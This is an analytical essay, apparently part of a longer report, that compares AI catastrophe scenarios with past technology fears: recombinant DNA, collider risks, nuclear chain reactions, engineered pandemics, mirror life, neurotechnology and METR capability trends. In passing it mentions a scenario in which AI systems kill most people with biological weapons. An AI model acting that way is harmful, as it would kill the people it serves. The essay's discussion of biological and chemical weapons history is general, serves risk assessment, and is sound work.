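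In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues publicly asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any experimental data existed.

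The letter mentions cancer and other diseases, but nothing like the end of the world. The public got its more dramatic picture from fiction such as Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*. Crichton later wrote *Prey*, about a swarm of nanobots, and so helped to popularise both scares.

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Time's *Doomsday* found no comparable attempt at self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

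In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". Most of those present concluded that the work should continue under strict rules, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976.

The rules matched the precautions to the experiment. Researchers followed ordinary good laboratory practice at the lowest of four levels. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks in protective clothing and showered on the way out. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. For the strictest biological category, researchers had to check the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

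The NIH had written the rules so that it could amend them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. The NIH loosened the rules considerably starting in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered *E. coli*.

The fear of recombinant microbes was much better grounded than the fear of grey goo. The technology existed, and bacteria do live in people and swap genes with one another. Nobody had seen a recombinant microbe do any harm, and researchers could test for harm in small, contained experiments before anyone depended on the answer. The results were reassuring about the sort of work researchers were doing in the 1970s, but they don't settle how dangerous deliberately engineered pathogens would be, or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built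 from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

### Fears that physicists answered with calculations

In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause others, the whole atmosphere might burn. His colleagues could not test this in a small, contained experiment, so they had to calculate whether the reaction would produce energy faster than it lost it. They found that the energy would radiate away too quickly for the reaction to keep going.

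In a second-hand account in Wired, Joy writes that a revised calculation reduced the estimated danger to three in a million, and that Teller was later able to dismiss it entirely. The figure is doubtful. It seems to come from a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's work, maintained that ignition was impossible. A true risk of three in a million would have been alarming, since with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it is equivalent to roughly 7,000 expected deaths from a single test. The physicists exploded the bomb on 16 July without igniting the atmosphere.

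More than half a century later, similar fears surrounded two particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State, and the other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. People worried about three possible accidents:

- Empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state, and a collision might start a bubble of lower-energy "true vacuum" that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.
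- A collision might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical "strange" matter that turned ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had converted the Earth.
- A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet instead of evaporating.

The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can supply. The comparison is imperfect because whatever a cosmic ray creates flies off at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave something slow enough to react with the matter around it. A 1999 analysis for RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets from those collisions should eventually end up inside stars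 and make them explode. The analysis used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take a number like this at face value, because it is the probability of disaster only if the safety argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

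P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The second term of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

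Scientific mistakes are common enough to take seriously. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the leading journals do. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is the closest example to Teller's problem. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The yield was fifteen megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

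The RHIC analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

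Ord and colleagues dwell on the mistake, but it also matters that the conclusion held despite it. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, and they concede that P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is very hard to estimate. They calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, then P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, but nobody had justified a higher one either.

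They did praise the structure of the LHC's safety case. It first argued that several different theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If that was wrong, a second argument suggested that the black holes would keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that failed too, a third showed that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Having a further argument to fall back on if one fails adds more assurance than making a single calculation more precise.

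Michelangelo Mangano, who helped to write that safety case, once spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such dangers, cites the remark as an example of a number that lacks robustness. That seems right, because nobody has produced an argument reliable enough to fail only once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The LHC has been colliding particles for well over a decade without producing any known black holes.

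### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell tell this story in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to warn against claiming that a powerful technology will never arrive.

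Rutherford had a good reason for what he said. Physicists splitting atoms at the time put in far more energy than they got out, because most of their particles missed. Szilard saw that neutrons might get round this, because they have no electric charge and so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would keep doubling.

The idea of an atomic bomb came from fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs destroying the world's cities in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard read about a year before his discovery. Szilard took the danger seriously enough to assign his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he was among the physicists who called for secrecy, and he also helped persuade the American government to look into building a bomb because he feared Germany would build one first.

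Szilard's fear was badly grounded in 1933 by the standard of the four links, because he knew of no element that behaved as the chain reaction required. A sceptic could fairly have accused him of the if-and-then reasoning that Nordmann attacked. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium, and within months physicists found that it gives off spare neutrons when it splits. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than twelve years after Rutherford's remark.

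Grey goo and the chain reaction therefore looked similar at the start, since each depended on a discovery that nobody had made. Physicists found the element they needed in about five years, but after forty years nobody has found a way to build an assembler. It is hard to see how anyone could have told the two apart in advance just by how much they sounded like fiction.

Dafoe and Russell conclude that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. Their example shows that it was foolish to say "never" about nuclear energy. But they chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong, and Smalley's admirers could cite assemblers as a case in which the sceptic has so far been right. Wells's fear came true only in part. Nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, but there has been no war that destroyed nearly all of them.

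### The reference class problem

To estimate the probability of an AI doomsday from these stories, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases that resemble AI. Any new case belongs to many classes, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster chooses. This is called the reference class problem.

A sceptic might compare AI doomsday scenarios with every past prediction that a technology would wipe out humanity, none of which has come true. Someone more worried might compare them with leading scientists' warnings about technologies in their own fields, including recombinant DNA, which proved fairly harmless, and the atomic bomb, which proved destructive. A third person might compare them with meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one, such as humans and the mammoths they probably helped drive to extinction.

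The four cases don't fit comfortably into a single class. Berg and colleagues were not predicting extinction, and nobody ever built a grey goo machine. The fear of a nuclear chain reaction came true in the sense that the weapon was built and killed people on a huge scale, but none of the four cases ended with everyone dead.

Counting forecasters instead of technologies doesn't help much, because the same person can be wrong about one technology and roughly right about another. Joy was wrong about assemblers, but in the same Wired essay he expected that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A single expensive AI chip now comes close to that, at least for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

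There is no neutral way to choose which past fears to compare with AI. Any choice has to rest on an argument that the cases share a feature that affects the outcome. Sounding like science fiction is a poor candidate, since the nuclear chain reaction sounded like science fiction too and proved possible. Depending on a machine that nobody knows how to build is a better one, because it explains why grey goo never materialized. Judging whether AI in 2026 fits that description requires evidence about AI itself, which a list of past scares can't provide.

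### What ten clean cases would show

Suppose that people could agree on a class after all, and that it contained ten feared technologies and no disasters. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record like this. If the event has happened s times in n cases, his rule of succession puts the probability that it happens in the next case at

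(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no disasters in ten cases, this gives (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8 per cent.

The rule treats the chance of disaster, p, as unknown and starts by giving every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. The probability of seeing ten clean cases is (1 − p)¹⁰, so a clean record counts heavily against high values of p and barely against low ones. The average of p, using the updated weights, is one in twelve.

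The 8 per cent figure shows how little ten cases can establish, and it is not an estimate of the chance of doom from AI. The same rule would give 17 per cent after four cases without a disaster and about 1 per cent after a hundred. Reaching one in a million would take 999,998 technologies without a disaster.

Laplace's rule also relies on assumptions that fit technological doom badly:

- Every case has the same chance of disaster, as though recombinant DNA and hydrogen bombs were throws of one die.
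- The cases are independent, so that what people learn from one scare does not affect the next.
- Whoever compiled the list did so without regard to how the cases ended.
- Before any evidence comes in, all values of the chance are equally likely. This means that the first technology on the list starts with a 50 per cent chance of ending the world.

The last assumption is the easiest to attack. A sceptic might reasonably start with a much lower figure, say 1 per cent, and hold it as firmly as if it rested on one disaster in a hundred earlier cases. Ten cases without a disaster would then lower it to one in 110, or about 0.9 per cent. That estimate is low almost entirely because of the starting assumption, since the ten historical cases barely changed it.

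The record rules out some extreme views. If every technology in the class had an even chance of causing disaster, ten in a row would avoid it only about once in a thousand tries. But if each had one chance in ten, all ten would avoid it about 35 per cent of the time. The track-record claim is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks most new technologies will probably kill us, but a weak one to someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk from one particular technology at somewhat more than 10 per cent.

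### Survivors and precautions

Two further complications would remain even if somebody compiled a much longer list.

Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the Earth applies to history generally. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone looking back will find none, whether the past was safe or merely lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence. The past is still useful, because people survive and record smaller disasters, and Ord and colleagues recommended checking risk estimates against those. If engineered microbes had been as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, one would expect at least a few laboratory outbreaks by now. This check works less well for a risk like a vacuum bubble, which has no smaller version.

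The other complication is that people can prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the warning. The clearest example is the ozone layer. Governments banned most of the chemicals that were destroying it, and the worst predictions did not come true, so it would be a mistake to count the warning as a false alarm.

Recombinant DNA is a less clear example than people sometimes suggest, because the moratorium probably didn't prevent a plague. Later work showed the dangers to be minimal. Berg made a more modest claim, which the National Library of Medicine repeats, that the technology may owe much of its eventual success to the early caution. The precautions did let researchers find out whether they were wrong while the weakened bacteria were still contained in the lab.

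Genetic engineering had a good record in its first years while working under those precautions. A critic could fairly compare it with an AI industry that had also put off its riskiest experiments, agreed on rules before resuming them, and relaxed those rules only as results came in.

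## How well grounded are catastrophe scenarios from biotechnology and neuroscience?

The machines in "AI 2027" kill most people with biological weapons, so that scenario is partly a claim about biotechnology. Critics who call AI doom science fiction prefer to compare it with mind control, a fear that comes from neuroscience. Some scenarios in each field are more speculative than others, because both fields include weapons that have already killed people and technologies that nobody knows how to build.

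### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a disease that someone deliberately made or altered. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, but many of the steps from the technology to the disaster have historical precedents.

Governments have turned dangerous microbes into weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest programme in history to make them. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Roza Gazieva, a doctor on duty at Hospital No. 24, recalls in Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* that patients lay in the corridors because there was no room elsewhere, and that four died in one night. Doctors discovered the anthrax only days later, during an autopsy on a patient they thought had died of an aneurysm. At least 66 people died.

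Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, which limited the death toll. The evidence about contagious diseases comes mainly from natural outbreaks. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe. Contagious microbes have also escaped from laboratories. In 1977 a strain of flu reappeared after about twenty years and spread around the world. It was so similar to samples from around 1950 that many experts suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. A year later, smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed the medical photographer Janet Parker.

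Scientists have also changed how a disease spreads. In 2011 two teams altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In one of the studies, none of the ferrets that caught it through the air died. A doomsday pathogen would have to spread fast and kill most of the people it infected, and these experiments did not show that anyone can make one that does both.

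Epidemiologists understand fairly well how a contagious disease gets from a few cases to mass harm. Suppose each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

If R is 3, z is about 94 per cent. A disease that killed half of the people it infected would then kill about 47 per cent of humanity, or nearly four billion people. The formula exaggerates the death toll, because people would avoid one another long before that, but it shows that predicting a catastrophe requires only ordinary epidemiology.

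A disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany, so it would not cause extinction. There is no good evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild.

The nearest thing to an experiment on whether a released disease could wipe out a species began in 1950, when Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and the population fell from roughly 600 million to 100 million in about two years. Milder strains then took over, because rabbits that lived longer had more time to pass them on, and the survivors bred more resistant young. A second deadly virus escaped from an island test site in 1995, but Australia still has plenty of rabbits. This is mildly reassuring about a single release, but less so about an enemy who keeps releasing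 new diseases until everyone is dead.

Human defences against disease have a mixed record. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but the World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though the first vaccines arrived within a year. Attackers fail as well. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, so nobody fell ill. We can't tell from the history of biological weapons whether AI could have corrected that kind of mistake.

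Observational evidence therefore supports most of the steps that would lead to a pandemic killing many millions of people. Extinction scenarios depend on the assumptions that somebody could make a pathogen that spreads rapidly and kills almost everyone it infects, that somebody would want to release it, and that every defence and every isolated community would fail.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a much stranger idea. Many molecules in living things have a handedness, meaning that they differ from their mirror images as a left glove differs from a right one. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

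*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024) warned in the journal Science that nobody should create a mirror organism. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and they published a 299-page technical report alongside the article. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds while studying the danger. This counts slightly in the warning's favour, because some of them were arguing against work they had wanted to do.

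They were mainly worried about the shape of a mirror bacterium's molecules. Enzymes that break molecules down and receptors that detect invaders for the immune system work by fitting the molecules they meet, and they often can't bind to a mirror image. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but can't get any energy from it. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the viruses that normally keep bacterial numbers down might not be able to infect it. If it got out of a laboratory and could find enough food, it might spread through the soil and the sea and cause fatal infections in many species.

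The scenario starts with a mirror organism, and nobody has made one. In a Think Global Health article, two of the authors put the technology 10 to 30 years away. Jack Szostak, another author and a Nobel laureate, thinks it is "probably quite some ways off". *The story of mirror life* (2025) estimates 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard, and a range that wide mostly means nobody knows how long it will take.

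This resembles grey goo, which Bill Joy once expected within 20 years. However, Drexler never had a working part of an assembler, whereas chemists have already made some working parts of a mirror cell. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, researchers have begun to synthesise left-handed DNA and RNA, and proteins that can make them. Chemistry works the same way in mirror image for all practical purposes, so every ordinary bacterium is evidence that its mirror image could live, at least on mirror-image food. Drexler also pointed to bacteria, but he wanted a tougher machine that worked on different principles.

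The second link has been shown for molecules but not yet for organisms. Chemists have long known that mirror-image molecules resist digestion and often fail to provoke an immune response, and drug developers use both properties. Nobody has observed whether an animal can fight off a mirror infection. Scientists could test much of the argument safely by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins, which can't reproduce. If those cells reacted strongly, the warning would be much weaker.

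The most obvious objection concerns the third link. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients have no handedness, so it would not necessarily starve, but a bacterium that barely grew could hardly take over an ecosystem. The paper argued only that a "sufficiently robust" mirror bacterium might thrive outside the laboratory. It stated that condition explicitly, as Nordmann demanded, and tried to explain how it might be met.

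By the same symmetry, a mirror-image antibiotic should kill a mirror bacterium as well as the ordinary drug kills an ordinary one. Chemists might make enough for hospitals, but nobody could treat every forest and wheat field. The policy institute RAND therefore concludes in *Mirror Life* that prevention is the only reliable defence.

The other main objection to the warning is that prevention could hold back useful research. Mirror-image molecules, for example, could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. RAND Europe notes in *Mirror life research trajectories* that there is no established way to decide which experiments to restrict, or to restrict them without delaying legitimate work on synthetic cells.

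Scientific bodies took up the question in 2025 and 2026 but have mostly discussed it without reaching decisions. The National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which under the Academies' rules record participants' opinions and are not a consensus finding. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group that works on the risks of mirror life, paid for the workshop and helped set its scope. According to PSM7's *Учені створюють нову форму життя, яка може загрожувати людству*, the United Nations' scientific advisory board went further, judging mirror life to be at least a decade away and calling for international rules before then.

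Governments have been slower, and had not yet set out any policy response when Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* on 31 July 2026. There have been signs of interest since then, but the evidence is second-hand. According to РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, American government documents have started to mention mirror organisms, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were supposed to discuss a ban in September. It is unclear from the Ukrainian report whether they did.

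RAND published a strategy for the United States on the same day in July. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that the strategy calls for early agreement with China and rejects secrecy as infeasible and destabilising. RAND also argues that governments can't just wait and adapt, because there would be few reliable early warning signs. That claim about warning signs seems too strong, because a laboratory would have to pass several difficult stages before it could make a living mirror cell, such as making a mirror-image version of the machinery that builds proteins, and other scientists would probably notice. RAND's own European researchers are mapping those stages.

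Mirror life is harder to test safely than recombinant DNA was in the 1970s. Researchers then could make a weakened form of the organism they feared and watch what it did. With a mirror bacterium, the decisive experiment might itself cause the accident. This is a good reason to learn as much as possible from harmless molecules first, but the untested steps in the scenario remain just as uncertain.

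### Delgado's bull

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, implanted fine wires in a bull's brain and, in 1963, stood in a bullring in Córdoba with a radio transmitter. When the bull charged, he pressed a button and it stopped. He pressed another and the bull "obediently turned to the right and trotted away", according to The New York Times' *Delgado's Mind Controlled Bull* (1965). The newspaper described the bull as obeying commands in its brain, and dated the event a year later than most accounts do.

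Delgado experimented on people too. Schleim (2021), in *Neurorights in History*, retells the case of a 20-year-old woman with epilepsy and violent rages, whom doctors had committed to a ward for the criminally insane. Delgado sent a current into her amygdala, a part of the brain, while she was playing the guitar and singing. Seven seconds later she threw the guitar away and attacked the wall. He got the same result on another day. He also made the dominant male in a monkey colony so placid by remote control that the other monkeys stopped showing it their usual respect.

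In a 1969 book, José Delgado proposed a "psychocivilized society", in which brain science would help people to master their aggression. He wanted the government to make the conquest of the human mind a national goal like the Moon landing. His critics complained that he was preparing the way for mind control, according to Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control*. That fear came easily in the same decade as the film *The Manchurian Candidate*.

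In 1973 the psychologist Elliot Valenstein examined the evidence and found that it fell well short of the claims in the headlines. He thought the current had probably interrupted the bull's movements in general rather than specifically making it less aggressive, though the two effects would look very similar. He also argued that electrodes would never control people precisely, because surgeons could not place them accurately enough, brains differ, and the same current can have different effects depending on a person's history, the situation, and what the person has learned since the last stimulation. He called the control of individuals or groups by this method a "very remote possibility".

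Later results mostly supported him. INHN's *A Distinguished but Controversial Career*, a profile by a network of historians of psychiatric drugs, concludes that the effects of Delgado's stimulation were imprecise and that others had trouble repeating them. Surgeons now treat Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes, but relieving a tremor is very different from controlling what somebody wants.

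Even if Valenstein was wrong and the electrodes worked perfectly, each victim would still have to undergo brain surgery and have a working implant and someone to operate it. A government that could do this to a whole population would already control that population.

The technology could do serious harm on a smaller scale. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) describes how the American government funded research in the 1970s on using brain surgery and electrical stimulation to control urban unrest. The research's promoters treated violence in Black neighbourhoods as a fault in people's brains. Civil rights groups fought the programme, and states such as Oregon and California later regulated psychosurgery. The opponents were right to be alarmed, even though nobody could have put electrodes in the brains of a whole city's population.

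### What brain decoders can read

A brain decoder is software that turns recordings of brain activity into words or pictures. The best speech decoders use implants and work while a paralysed person tries to speak. Sankaran and Chiong report that these decoders now cover a vocabulary of 125,000 words with nearly perfect accuracy.

Silent speech is closer to what people mean by thought. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with paralysis who already had tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently spoke sentences shown on a screen, and a computer decoded the words in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14 to 33 per cent of the words wrong. When two of the participants used the 125,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was 26 to 54 per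 cent.

These people had volunteered, undergone surgery and spent many hours training the system. But Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up words that nobody had asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to use words, the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. When the team asked people to think about, for example, a favourite film quotation, the output was largely gibberish, and the team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thinking.

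The leak is real but fairly small, and it affects only people who have the implant. Kunz and colleagues also found ways to stop it. They trained one decoder to treat silent speech as silence, and they gave one participant a mental password that unlocked the system. The computer correctly detected whether the participant was using the password 98.75 per cent of the time.

Decoding without surgery would matter more for mass surveillance. In June 2026 Meta described a system that reads magnetic signals from outside the head while a person types. It was trained on recordings of nine people who each typed for ten hours, and it got 39 per cent of the words wrong on average, according to *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). These machines are large, usually stand in a shielded room, and require the person to keep fairly still. Typing is also a deliberate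 physical act, so the result is little evidence that such a system could read private thoughts.

Some of the reported progress in decoding text from brain recordings does not come from the brain signals. In experiments where people listen to speech, researchers often give the software the time at which each word begins. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the brain recordings with artificial signals, kept the timing, and reproduced almost the entire gain that an earlier team had obtained by decoding several words together. The software could apparently learn a lot from the rhythm of the sentences. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), warns that a system that picks the right sentence from a short list needs different tests from one that transcribes speech word for word, even though both produce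 text.

Other decoders aim at meaning. For *Mind captioning*, published in 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa recorded people's brain activity as they watched or remembered short videos, and used the recordings to generate written descriptions of the scenes. He calls his method an interpretive interface, not a literal reconstruction of what is in somebody's mind. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) makes the same point about all such systems, which learn how a kind of content usually appears in brain data and then infer the most probable content. Ienca adds that relying on interpretation does not make them harmless, since reading a stranger's diary takes interpretation too.

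An unwilling person can usually spoil an attempt to decode their thoughts from brain scans. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas found that volunteers in a scanner could make a decoder less accurate by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. A decoder trained on one person also did badly when used on another.

Thought-reading devices could conceivably lead to an existential catastrophe. A regime that could detect every disloyal thought might never fall, and humanity would then permanently lose control of its future. But the devices would have to work on strangers who resisted them, and the regime would have to scan a whole population often enough to catch a conspiracy. It would also need a way to stay in power forever once it knew who its enemies were. Nobody has worked out how any of this would happen. Governments already learn a great deal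 from cheaper methods, such as informers and telephone records.

Sankaran and Chiong think that some stories about mind-reading spread because they are based on the assumption that the technology will work. They compare these stories with fears of "designer babies" and with AI "doomerism", which they suggest some developers encourage because it makes their products seem powerful. That suggestion, like Paris Marx's similar charge of hype, provides little evidence about whether the AI systems are in fact powerful.

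### Drugs as weapons

Drugs that act on the central nervous system are the only neuroscience weapon to have killed many people at once. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl, meant to put everyone to sleep, and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the gas. A dose that makes one person drowsy can stop another from breathing, and nobody could control how much each hostage inhaled.

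Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando have worked for years to stop governments from developing such weapons. In *Lost in the Gap* (2023), they argued that toxins and chemicals that regulate the body fall into a gap between the biological and chemical weapons treaties, neither of which deals with them properly. In 2021, the members of the chemical weapons treaty had decided that police may not use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system, which closed part of the gap but not the part that concerns research.

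In November 2025 the two men published a book, *Preventing Weaponization of CNS-acting Chemicals*, which CBW Magazine (2026) reviewed favourably. They recommend a working group on incapacitating drugs, along with better monitoring, training and definitions, but say they do not want to hold back medical research. The press coverage was more excited. Slashdot, for example, titled its story *Mind-Altering 'Brain Weapons' No Longer Only Science Fiction, Say Researchers*.

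The title is accurate about the weapons, since one was used in the Moscow siege, but Crowley and Dando describe a danger to crowds, prisoners and protesters, not to the human species. A drug doesn't copy itself, so somebody has to manufacture every dose and get it into every victim, and a cloud of gas thins out as it spreads. The same limit applies to Delgado's electrodes and to brain scanners. A virus, however, can spread from person to person after one successful release. This is the main reason why a path to global catastrophe has been described for biotechnology but not, so far, for neuroscience.

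### Which scenarios are science fiction?

Controlling whole populations through their brains can fairly be called science fiction. The devices don't exist, the famous demonstration on a bull probably did not show what people thought it showed, and nobody has explained how to get from controlling one animal to controlling a nation. Secretly reading the thoughts of an unwilling population is also science fiction for now, although better sensors could change that.

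Engineered pandemics should not be dismissed as science fiction. People can dispute how likely one is, or whether it could cause human extinction, but governments have made biological weapons and diseases have killed on a catastrophic scale. Incapacitating drugs are not science fiction either, because they are real weapons, although they do not threaten the world.

Mirror life is hard to classify as science fiction. No one has built a mirror bacterium, but scientists can test part of the warning about it by ordering mirror-image proteins from a laboratory and checking how an enzyme reacts to them. If they heed the warning and never build the organism, we may never learn whether the warning was right.

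People who compare AI doom with dangers from other fields therefore have to say which danger they mean, because engineered pandemics are among the best-supported catastrophe scenarios and mind control has hardly any support beyond its first step. Mirror life may be the fairest comparison, since, as with AI, experts are warning about something nobody has built and basing the warning on parts that already work.

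## Do measured trends in AI capability set its scenarios apart?

AI researchers have dozens of graphs of progress in AI, but nobody ever graphed progress towards grey goo, because there was no assembler to measure. The best-known AI graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and tracks the length of the tasks those systems can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". If the graph measures what people think it does, the defenders of AI scenarios have evidence that Eric Drexler and Bill Joy never had for assemblers.

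### How METR measures a task

METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. It hires people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow time. METR uses an expert's estimate for some tasks where it has no reliable timings.

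An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the system's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/β).

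METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly one chance in four of completing an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. The system usually finishes such a task several times faster. METR compares these tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project, so the horizon does not mean that the system can do any two hours of office work.

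### From minutes to a working week

These are the 50 per cent horizons of some leading models:

| Model | Date | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | roughly 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

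GPT-5's figure is higher here because METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January, using more tasks and new testing software. This change alone raised GPT-5's result by more than half, so the individual numbers are fairly uncertain.

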